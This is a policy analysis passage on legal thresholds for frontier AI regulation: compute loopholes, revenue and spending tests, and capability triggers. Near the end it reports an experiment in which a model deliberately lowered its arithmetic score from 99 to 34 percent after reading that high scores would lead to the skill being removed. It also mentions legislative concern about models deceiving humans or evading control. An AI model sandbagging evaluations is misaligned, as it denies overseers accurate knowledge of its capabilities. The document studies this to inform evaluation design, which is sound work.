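A developer can also stay under a threshold by reaching the same capability with less training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to do this, mainly in relation to Executive Order 14110 and the EU AI Act.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialized set of data. The executive order did not clearly count it toward the threshold, so a developer could stop a training run just below the threshold and call the rest fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning produced a statistically significant gain of about 2 percent in general performance once it reached 14.4 percent of the original training compute. They recommended counting it from 15 percent upward. A 15 percent floor would miss some large gains in narrow skills. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues cite,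 fine-tuning a small model with about 2 percent of its original compute raised its score on a school mathematics test from 45 to 68 percent. SB 53 closes the loophole more simply by counting all fine-tuning.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is harder to deal with. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar forms of reuse can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten, so a model that would take 3 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch might take 3 × 10^24. The Commission does not count the larger model's training compute toward the smaller model's total. Casper and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, as an example of what such a rule leaves out. Its developer reported direct costs of under $6 million, which excluded the cost of training the stronger model that DeepSeek-V3 had learned from. Counting the larger model's compute has a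 drawback too. If a laboratory distilled ten small models from one large one, each of the ten would be assigned all of the large model's training compute, and a model small enough to run on a phone could legally count as a frontier model.

In model expansion, a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it, which saves between 20 and 76 percent of the compute, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. Even a 20 percent saving would cut a run from 1.2 × 10^26 operations to 9.6 × 10^25. The Commission requires developers to count the compute behind any existing parameters they reuse, but the total can still be lower than for a model trained from scratch.

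The last loophole involves inference, the use of a finished model. A model that uses more computation on each answer, for instance by reasoning at length or making many attempts, can match one with much more training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. A model trained with 10^24 operations could then perform like one trained with 10^26 and still be under both the EU threshold for systemic-risk models and the American one. The developer pays for the extra inference compute each time someone uses the model, so this approach is unattractive for a popular chatbot but more practical for somebody who needs only a few very good answers.

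These techniques probably matter most for companies just behind the leaders. Erben and colleagues point out that the largest laboratories have tended to use efficiency gains to build larger models. A company competing to build the best model has little reason to limit its compute to avoid a safety report.

### Proving that a model crossed the threshold

Sources disagree about whether any model has passed 10^26 operations, mostly because they were written at different times. Pistillo and Villalobos knew of none in December 2024, when about 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25. Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that the research group Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025).

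Such figures are estimates by outsiders. To find models above 10^25, Epoch AI searched for those that matched or beat the benchmark scores of the weakest models known to exceed that figure. It then estimated their compute, though several developers had disclosed too little for a direct estimate. Epoch AI was therefore using capability to identify models that might have used a lot of compute, whereas legislators chose compute because it predicts capability. The flagship models are among the hardest to check. In 2025 Erben and colleagues noted that, among companies with reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods or how it divided its compute.

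A regulator can make a better estimate if the developer hands over its records. It can then compare the two methods of estimation, and a large gap between them would suggest an error or omission. But when several processes share a chip, its records cannot show which operations served which purpose, so they are a poor way to settle whether a particular activity counts. Chip records are also bulky, since in a cluster of 100,000 chips some piece of hardware fails about every half hour. Erben and colleagues suggest summary figures instead of individual logs.

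Undeclared training runs are harder to find. Cloud providers could help, but Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether the AI Act gives authorities access to the providers' data, and some developers own their chips. The remaining options are to rely on whistleblowers and to look for models that perform suspiciously well for their reported compute. A better training method could also explain such performance, so it would justify an investigation but not prove a violation.

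### How many models will be above the threshold

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year as chips improve and investment grows. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected how many notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP under three scenarios, which differ mainly in how much companies invest and how widely that investment is spread.

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 |
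|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

The median scenario assumes that the largest training run's compute keeps growing 4.6-fold a year. Epoch AI counted only notable models, such as highly cited or expensive ones, and did not separately count versions built on the same training run. The full number of models above the threshold could therefore be higher, especially once the leading models far exceed 10^26.

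Many more models will exceed the EU's lower figure, between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028 according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast on the site of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold works best when it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because a regulator has the staff to examine only a limited number.

Because of this growth, the threshold will stop separating the leading developers from the rest, but developers will still be able to tell whether it covers them. A developer planning a run of 2 × 10^26 operations in 2030 will know that it is covered, as it would today. In the American states, the revenue test slows the spread of the heavier duties, but the EU has no such test.

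### The argument over compute as a proxy

The main arguments for and against compute thresholds date from 2024. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Casper and colleagues quote, defended compute thresholds because compute correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. The Institute for Law & AI has also supported thresholds. Sara Hooker, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, objected that many techniques greatly improve a model without adding to its training compute. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter added that developers would design models to fall under the threshold without making them any less dangerous.

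Developments since then have favored the critics on accuracy. Erben and colleagues estimate that when Meta built Llama 3.1 405B, fine-tuning on example answers took only about 1 percent as much compute as the original training run. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model of early 2025, the share spent after the original run was about 20 percent. Developers were also starting to get better results by letting models reason for longer, which adds nothing to the compute counted toward the threshold. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, acknowledge in their 2025 study that the link between the original training run and capability has weakened.

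The study still recommends compute, because every other measure available before release does worse on the points that Heim and Koessler listed. The argument is strong on foreseeability, since a company commits its chips and money before training. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers know whether they will cross a threshold one to three weeks before the main run begins. This estimate fits a model that gets most of its compute from one large planned run, but it fits the invented model less well. More than half of that model's compute came from reinforcement learning and synthetic data, either of which a developer can extend if early results are good.

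### Who can change the number

The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure by delegated act, which it adopts itself and which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. France and Germany pushed for a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025), a report for the news service MLex. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026 the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update.

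Part of the difficulty is that there are good reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it. Better training methods let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Regulators' limited capacity is a reason to raise it, and so is the possibility that society learns to cope with abilities that once seemed dangerous. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year.

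A threshold could also adjust itself by staying, for example, at a tenth of the largest known training run. If that run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the largest run grew 4.6-fold in a year, the threshold would rise to 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP would then be covered if released in the first year, but an identical model released in the second year would not. The threshold would stay close to the frontier, but a company could no longer tell whether its model was covered without knowing how much compute its largest competitor had used.

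California has gone furthest toward a fixed threshold. Its law provides for yearly recommendations, but only the legislature can change the number. A developer planning a training run for next year can therefore rely on the threshold of 10^26 operations, even if that number no longer makes sense.

Counting rules can change faster than the threshold because the Commission can revise its guidelines without a delegated act. It expects the list of excluded activities to change with the technology. In 2025 it raised the indicative figure for general-purpose models from 10^22 in the consultation draft to 10^23 in the final text (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). If it decided to count the compute used to train the larger models from which small models are distilled, some small models would immediately cross the unchanged threshold of 10^25.

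A power to revise the threshold may not be enough. Under the American export controls on supercomputers, ordinary computers kept exceeding the threshold, and eventually the measure itself became obsolete. Both could happen with training compute. Raising the threshold will solve the problem if ordinary companies start to train models with 10^26 operations, but no training compute threshold will work if developers get most of a model's capability from inference. In that case, the Commission could add benchmarks and other indicators through a delegated act, while California's legislature would have to write a new definition.

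## How certain is a revenue or spending threshold?

A company's revenue is easier to prove than its training compute because the company already has to calculate it for its tax return, lenders and shareholders, and an outside auditor often checks it. Accountants have detailed standards for measuring revenue, and judges regularly read accounts in tax, fraud and bankruptcy cases. Training compute has no established auditing profession or standard.

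Companies also have a reason not to understate their revenue, because investors pay more for a company that sells more. A start-up that reported $480 million in revenue to a state and $520 million to its investors for the same year would have misled one of them. Developers have no similar reason to avoid understating their compute.

Private companies in the US generally don't have to publish accounts, so a rival or a journalist may have to guess whether one has crossed a revenue threshold. An attorney general can demand the accounts in an investigation, but even then the state laws leave some doubt about whose revenue counts, what counts as revenue, and when a company has to measure it.

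### Whose revenue counts

The $500 million threshold in the three state laws applies to the combined revenue of a developer and its affiliates. In SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, an affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. New York's law uses the same wording, and neither law defines control.

A parent that owns all of a developer's shares plainly controls it, but it is less clear whether an investor with 30 percent of the votes and a board seat does. Under US securities rules, control means the power to direct the company's management and policies, which this investor may lack. US banking law treats 25 percent of a class of voting shares as control. If the investor is a large technology company, the securities test would probably leave a start-up with $50 million in revenue in the lower tier, while the banking test would put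 it in the upper tier. The law firm Steptoe, in *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, reads "affiliates" as potentially including major investors.

If one fund controls both a small laboratory and a supermarket chain, the supermarket's sales count toward the laboratory's $500 million revenue threshold. The laboratory can foresee this only if it knows what else the fund controls.

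New York's disclosure statement will help the regulator trace ownership links between affiliates. A privately held large frontier developer must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did in the previous five years. But a company files the statement only if it already accepts that it is a large frontier developer, so the regulator won't have the list when affiliates are in dispute.

A foreign parent's revenue counts too, because the definitions are not limited to sales in the United States. A laboratory inside a large Chinese or European group could therefore be in the upper tier with its first frontier model, before it has sold anything. For a smaller foreign group, the exchange rate may matter. Revenue of €450 million is $486 million at $1.08 to the euro and $518 million at $1.15, and the definitions don't specify a rate. A state would also find it hard to make a private company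 with no American office hand over its accounts.

### What counts as revenue

Suppose a cloud company sells $100 of access to a developer's model and keeps $20. The developer might record $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, or only $80 of revenue. Under accounting standards, the correct figure depends on whether the developer controls the service until the customer receives it, and in a complicated partnership, who controls it is open to argument.

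OpenAI's figures for 2026 show how much reported revenue can depend on how a company counts sales through partners. The company had indicated annualized revenue of $70 billion for September, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026). Annualized revenue is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, typically one month's multiplied by twelve. Mills's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026), in Axios, put the September figure at $50 billion. The higher figure counted sales through partners in full.

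Both figures are at least 100 times the legal threshold, so the dispute doesn't affect OpenAI's status. A similar dispute could determine the status of a company near the threshold. A company with $400 million on the lower count would have $560 million on the higher one if its two figures differed in the same proportion.

SB 53 does not define "gross revenues". The word "gross" somewhat supports the higher count, but it may only mean revenue before expenses. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that New York's regulator has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act, while California's agency has no similar power. New York could therefore settle the question sooner, and the two states could then give different meanings to the same words.

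It is also unclear whether sales between affiliates count, because the definition refers only to what the companies "collectively had". If a laboratory licenses its model to its own sales subsidiary for $200 million, and the subsidiary sells access to customers for $350 million, adding the two companies' revenues gives $550 million. Consolidated accounts, which treat the group as one business, would show $350 million. That is the more sensible reading, since the group received only $350 million from outside.

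Interest could affect whether a laboratory that has raised a lot of money but sells little meets a revenue threshold. If it holds $13 billion at 4 percent interest, it earns $520 million a year. Accountants usually record this as other income, separate from revenue, but tax laws often include interest in gross receipts.

### The one-year lag

Even the choice of year has caused confusion. Steptoe refers to revenue in the preceding fiscal year, but SB 53 uses the calendar year. A company whose fiscal year ends in June has no annual accounts for the calendar year, so it has to combine parts of two fiscal years.

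A fast-growing company can pass a revenue threshold long before the higher tier applies to it. For example, a start-up that earns $10 million in January and grows by 20 percent a month earns about $74 million in December, or $892 million annualized, but only $396 million for the whole year. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, the company stays in the lower tier for all of the next year, when it would earn about $3.5 billion at the same growth rate.

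The lag gives companies some certainty, because a developer below the threshold on December 31 knows that sales growth will not move it into the upper tier for another year. A developer that ends the year close to $500 million has less certainty, because its status may change on January 1, weeks before it has closed its books and perhaps months before an auditor has checked them.

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would shorten the lag by applying its 36-month test on the first day of every month. The start-up in the example would pass the bill's $50 million revenue threshold by May of its first year. If it also met the spending test, it would have 90 days to publish a safety framework, provided the law had been in force long enough for that deadline to apply.

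### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Unlike training compute, revenue and spending describe a company rather than a model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan make a detailed case for basing regulation on the company. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House's science and technology office, and Ramakrishnan is a law professor at Yale.

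They argue that some dangers do not come from any single model. A developer may fail to protect a secret training method from foreign spies, or fail to vet an employee who later sabotages its safety systems. It may also run hundreds of small models together, none of them above the compute threshold. They compare AI developers with banks, whose products can become dangerous overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the bank. A medicine usually becomes no riskier after it leaves the factory. American law regulates many financial companies according to their size, but it regulates medicines one at a time.

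These are mainly arguments about what the duties should cover. A law could use compute to identify a developer and regulate everything the developer does, which Ball and Ramakrishnan call a sensible intermediate step. Two of their other arguments are about the trigger itself. The first is that compute misses some capable models. Their example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model that could outperform many frontier models in mathematics and coding but was almost certainly below 10^26 operations. The second is that the group of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their models do, so legislators would need to revise a company threshold less often.

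Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also prefers rules that cover developers. Its reason, given in *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), is that current systems get their abilities from a combination of models, surrounding software and computing power.

### Spending as the measure

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, covering anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Including plans removes most of the lag that comes from relying on the previous year's spending, and a regulator could look for evidence of those plans in budgets and chip orders.

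The threshold amount is exact, but the definition of the research that counts toward it is not. The research must have the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a model that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, with adaptability or reasoning comparable to typical human cognition. A company that spent $1.3 billion on AI, $400 million of it on a system for controlling warehouse robots, could argue that only $900 million counted.

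The FRONTIER Act's spending test explicitly counts spending in full when the developer pays or becomes liable for it, whichever accounting treatment the developer chooses. If a developer pays $1.2 billion for chips and spreads the cost over four years, its accounts show an expense of $300 million a year, but the bill counts the full $1.2 billion up front. The money must still be "attributable to" AI development or related work such as security and evaluation. If the chips are used half the time to answer customers' questions, the developer could argue that only half the price counts. It is also unclear how to value computing time that a cloud provider supplies in exchange for shares.

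Under the bill, the responsible Commerce Department official could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but only Congress could bring in more companies by lowering them. A change made by regulation would not apply for at least 180 days.

Companies could also try to divide their spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, for example through the common-control tests in banking regulation. They add that so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. Their answer is persuasive for a sham subsidiary, but less so for two independent companies that share the cost of a model for ordinary commercial reasons.

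### The arguments for revenue and for compute

Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* that training cost is too hard to assign when one company builds on another's model. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, which would benefit from a high revenue threshold. Their example is a small model that DeepSeek made by further training a version of Meta's Llama. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, but that all the research behind the model at both companies cost close to $1 billion.

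This objection is strong against a threshold based on the cost of one model, but much weaker against one based on a company's total spending, because DeepSeek and Meta each record their own spending in their accounts.

Appenzeller and Perault also argue that a company with high revenue can afford lawyers and auditors. That supports using revenue to decide who should bear the cost of compliance, but a company's revenue has little to do with whether its models are dangerous. The size of the threshold also matters. They suggest that the $100 billion revenue threshold in a Texas proposal would probably separate start-ups from large companies, but OpenAI would fall below it on either of its September 2026 revenue figures.

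In April 2025 comments on the Institute for Law & AI's site, Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo, giving their own views and not the institute's, preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. They reasoned that a threshold should be clear, measurable and verifiable, and should correlate with risk. Revenue is about as clear and measurable as compute and is easier to verify, but it correlates poorly with risk. A supermarket chain, for example, can have billions in revenue and no frontier model. The state laws avoid covering such a company by applying the revenue test only to companies that have already met the compute test.

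### Rich laboratories with little revenue

The main objection to a revenue test is that a laboratory can pay for a very capable model with investors' money. A $2 billion investment adds nothing to revenue, so the laboratory could avoid the heavier duties, and the fines attached to them, until it had customers. California's yearly review of SB 53's definitions is meant to keep the upper tier focused on "well-resourced" frontier developers, but a revenue test can leave some of them out because an AI laboratory usually has resources well before it has revenue.

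xAI, whose Grok-3 was above 10^26 operations by Epoch AI's estimate, came close to being a real example. It raised about $12 billion in 2024 and had little revenue of its own that year. SB 53 did not exist when the model came out, but xAI's own revenue would have left it in the lower tier. The affiliate rule would probably have moved it up, because Elon Musk controlled both xAI and the social network X, whose annual revenue was well above $500 million. A laboratory with the same investors and the same model, but no such sister company, would have stayed in the lower tier.

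Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, fits that description better financially. It planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, and by April 2025 it had reportedly raised about $3 billion. That made it a clear example of a rich laboratory without revenue. It was unclear whether it had a frontier model, because it had not published a model or a compute figure by then.

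The table assumes a laboratory that has trained a frontier model, has no revenue or affiliates, and spends $2 billion a year on general-purpose AI, including $500 million on training. Some of the proposed alternatives would cover such a laboratory. For example, the blueprint that Americans for Responsible Innovation published in August 2026 combines the 10^26 threshold with at least $100 million in training costs over the past year, and has no revenue condition.

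| Test for the heavier duties | Threshold, in addition to any compute test | Period | Is the laboratory covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | Over $500 million in revenue | Preceding calendar year | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Preceding 36 months, tested monthly | No |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Over $1 billion in AI research spending | Preceding calendar year, or plans for the current one | Yes |
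| Americans for Responsible Innovation | At least $100 million in training costs | Past year | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act doesn't cover the laboratory because a company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test. But the gap is much narrower than in the states, since the Act would cover the laboratory if its sales averaged $17 million a year.

*The Frontier Scenario*, Americans for Responsible Innovation's fictional account of the blueprint in use, follows a newly funded laboratory whose own engineers and lawyers can see that the law applies. The story calls the test "self-executing". But this case is easy because the planned training run would use about four times the threshold amount of compute, and the company has spent "well over" $100 million on training. A company that had spent $95 million or $105 million would need to know exactly which costs counted.

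### Do companies stay just below the threshold?

Some companies in other industries limit their size to avoid regulation. In France, many labor laws apply to firms with at least 50 employees, which must set up a works council, share profits with their staff and follow costlier procedures for large layoffs. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses data on the population of French firms from 1995 to 2007. Without the laws, the number of firms should fall smoothly as size increases. Instead, there were too many firms just below 50 employees and too few just above.

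"Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution" uses the cluster of French firms just below 50 employees to estimate the cost of labor laws that apply from that size. It estimates that the laws cost firms as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labor would. It puts the loss to the economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely, so the economy-wide figure depends heavily on an assumption about wages. The cluster itself is visible in the data, though some of it may come from firms that under-reported their staff.

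American banks behaved similarly after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which imposed extra rules on banks with assets above certain thresholds, including $10 billion. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Adrien Alvero, Sakai Ando and Kairong Xiao, 2023) used the clustering of banks below these thresholds to estimate what the rules cost. The estimated cost was substantial, but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates.

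Frontier AI companies have less reason than French firms to stop growing at a threshold. A French firm gives up little by not hiring a fiftieth employee. The start-up in the earlier example would give up about $3 billion in sales the next year to avoid some reports and the risk of fines, which California caps at $1 million per violation. At its growth rate, its annual revenue would rise from $450 million to the $500 million threshold in under three weeks. There are also too few frontier AI companies to detect clustering statistically, as the studies of French firms and American banks did.

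Delaying a sale is a more realistic way to stay below the threshold. A company heading for $510 million could postpone a $20 million contract from December to January, finish the year at $490 million and remain in the lower tier for another year. Under the FRONTIER Act's monthly test, the same delay would keep it there for only about another month. A company can stay below a spending threshold for longer, because it has more control over its research budget than its sales. A laboratory with no urgent need to expand could keep spending $950 million a year under a $1 billion threshold, much as a French firm stays at 49 employees.

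## Can a model's capabilities be measured well enough to start a legal duty?

Unlike spending and computation, which anyone can count in dollars and operations, capability has no unit of its own, so a capability-based trigger has to compare a model with something else. Drafters have used or proposed comparing it with the best existing models, a dangerous task, or a score on a named test.

### Comparison with the best models

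The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities compares a model with "the most advanced" general-purpose models but does not specify how many models that group includes. Toner and Fist distinguish a "thin" frontier, limited to models of unprecedented ability or scale, from a "thicker" one that also includes some models behind the leaders. A developer in fifth place would be outside the thin frontier but probably inside the thicker one.

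Models are also better at some things than others. Suppose the leading model scores 90 percent on a programming test and 60 percent on a biology test, and a new model scores 92 and 40. The new model matches the leader in programming but is well behind in biology and has a lower average. The Act leaves open whether it must match the leader in everything, on average, or in one important field.

Even on a single test, the ranking can depend on the method. Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) compared Gemini Ultra with OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. When each model saw five worked examples and answered once, GPT-4 led 86.4 percent to 83.7 percent. When each wrote out its reasoning 32 times and the testers combined the answers, Gemini Ultra led 90.0 percent to 87.3 percent. Gemini Ultra therefore matched or exceeded the most advanced model only under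 the second method.

The Commission can usually avoid this argument above 10^25 FLOP, because the presumption puts the burden of proof on the developer. Below that figure, it would have to make the comparison itself, and it would need reliable results for the competitors' models too.

A relative definition creates this uncertainty, but it never needs a new number. Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* favors a capability-based definition for the United States as well, updated by a federal body. Her definition would be based on the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk, so it would be closer to a list of dangerous abilities than to the EU's comparison.

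### Lists of dangerous abilities

Executive Order 14110 gave three examples of tasks of concern: "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in a wide range of targets; and evading human control through deception or obfuscation.

A list like this is closer to what legislators fear than any comparison between models, and a competitor's progress does not change it. But it is hard to tell when a model meets the list's criteria. On the Virology Capabilities Test (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 percent, while expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialties. That is strong evidence of knowledge, but it does not establish how much a beginner with the model could achieve in a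 laboratory, which is what "lowering the barrier of entry" refers to. Testing that directly requires a trial comparing people who have the model with people who do not, and then a decision about how large a difference is "substantial".

The order also covered a model that someone could easily modify to have such abilities, and it disregarded any safeguards the developer had added for users. Both provisions made sense because safeguards can be cheap to remove. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples for less than $0.20. But the provisions also made the trigger harder to foresee, because a developer had to judge what other people could make of its model as well as what the model could already do. The 10^26 figure governed reporting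 while the order was in force, so companies never had to settle what these words meant.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would attach criminal penalties to a list of abilities. The bill would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years in some cases. It is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

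Sanders and Casar changed the central definition in their superintelligence bill within three weeks. Their one-page summary of September 3, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed to cover systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. In the bill as introduced, a system has to beat human performance in most domains or tasks, as Stan reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). Both versions also cover a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

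"Most" is more precise than "a broad range" only if there is a list of tasks to count. A model that beats people at 60 of 100 listed tasks meets the test, but it would fail if somebody added 30 tasks that people do better, because 60 out of 130 is less than half. The result also depends on whether the model is compared with an average adult or a specialist.

The bill's widest provision concerns "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names others, including a system's capacity to deceive humans, to help design weapons of mass destruction, and to modify its own functions.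 Under the bill, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, inside a company or outside it.

Reason argues that this would outlaw models that leading laboratories already use. It cites the sponsors' September press release, which said that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, a listed characteristic, and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason also cites the evaluator METR, which calculated in early November that progress by Anthropic's models on clearly defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed since an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Lawyers could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but a prosecutor would only need to prove automation.

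The sponsors' public answer dates from September, before that criticism appeared. Roll Call reported that Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and expressed excitement about possible medical breakthroughs. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described the target as "machines humans cannot control". The sponsors' summary also has the proposed agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests they expected some systems to be repaired rather than destroyed.

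These replies do not remove the difficulty. Casar's statement about the pause is correct because the pause has a separate trigger. According to the bill's section-by-section summary, as Stan describes it, the pause covers systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, which a developer could check with the standard formula. The ban on precursors depends instead on a system's characteristics, and a system does not have to be uncontrollable to be banned. Someone who had downloaded a free model could possess an illegal system and have no practical way to test it.

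Criminal liability makes the uncertainty more serious. Reason notes that the penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. In American criminal law, a person is usually reckless if they know of a substantial risk and disregard it. A company that tested its model and found signs of a listed ability would therefore be easier to convict than one that had not tested it.

Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. A narrower ban could be clearer, but the current bill uses "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it.

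### A score on a named test

A legislature could make a capability trigger much less vague by naming a test and a pass mark. Participants in workshops that Toner and Fist held in 2023 suggested benchmark performance as one possible criterion. Toner and Fist concluded at the time that it was too early to write mandatory assessments into law because there was no agreed set of tests.

Once a model exists, a named test is the easiest kind of capability trigger to prove, since a regulator with access can run the test itself. It is harder to set a pass mark that stays meaningful. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 44 percent on MMLU in 2020. If a legislature had then set 80 percent as the mark of a frontier model, the rule would have worked well in 2023, when GPT-4 scored 86 percent. By April 2024 it would have covered a free model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. A very high pass mark can fail because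 tests contain mistakes. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, estimated that about 6.5 percent of MMLU's questions have errors, so a model that answered every question correctly could still be marked below 95 percent.

Chance also matters when a test is short, as tests of dangerous abilities often are. If a model solves half of n tasks, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly

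2 × √(0.25 / n).

If a model scores 50 percent, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is about 3 percentage points on a test of 1,000 tasks and about 16 on a test of 40. On the shorter test, its true success rate could be anywhere between 34 and 66 percent. If a legal duty began at 60 percent, whether it applied to the model could depend on which tasks were in the test.

METR's time horizon is a more durable measure because it is expressed in human working time instead of a percentage. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, public models would reach a legal threshold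 of 40 hours, a normal working week, in two months.

The same growth makes the horizon harder to measure. Timing three people on each of fifty 40-hour tasks would take 6,000 hours of skilled work, or $600,000 at $100 an hour, and the tasks might be too easy for models a few months later. METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on its coding and optimization tasks, which makes strong models harder to tell apart. Models are also improving on work that is hard to score, such as research where experts disagree about what counts as a good result. A trigger limited to checkable tasks would miss that progress, but adding hard-to-score work would make the trigger depend on the graders' judgment.

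### Why results vary

Testers can change a model's score without changing the model, for example by giving it better tools. SWE-bench Lite is a set of real programming problems from open-source projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) noted that GPT-4 solved 2.7 percent of them with an early set of supporting software and 28.3 percent with a later one.

A model's score can also rise when testers let it use more compute on each question. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle test, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that a preview version of o3 scored 75.7 percent within the normal spending limit and 87.5 percent with about 172 times as much compute. The target for the test's main prize was 85 percent, so whether the model reached it depended on the budget. A law would need to set the budget for testing, and a criminal or foreign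 government might spend more than the law assumed.

A model's test score can be too high if the questions have leaked into its training data. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested models on new questions written to match a widely used test in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new questions, though the leading models showed little sign of the problem. Keeping questions secret prevents leaks, but it also prevents a developer from running the official test before committing to a release. A regulator that wants both secrecy and foreseeability could publish sample questions, as driving examiners do.

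A model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues gave models an arithmetic test along with documents saying that the developer would remove the skill if a model scored above 50 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99 percent to 34 percent. A legal threshold would create the same situation outside the laboratory, because models learn from public documents, and those documents would state what follows from a high score. The experiment shows that a low score is weak evidence of inability when the model could connect the score with a consequence. But one experiment with an explicit prompt does not show that current models lower their scores this way in ordinary testing.

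Most of these problems lead testers to underestimate a model. Only leaked questions and similar test flaws make it seem more capable than it is. A high score on fresh questions is therefore stronger evidence that a model has a capability than a low score is that it lacks one.

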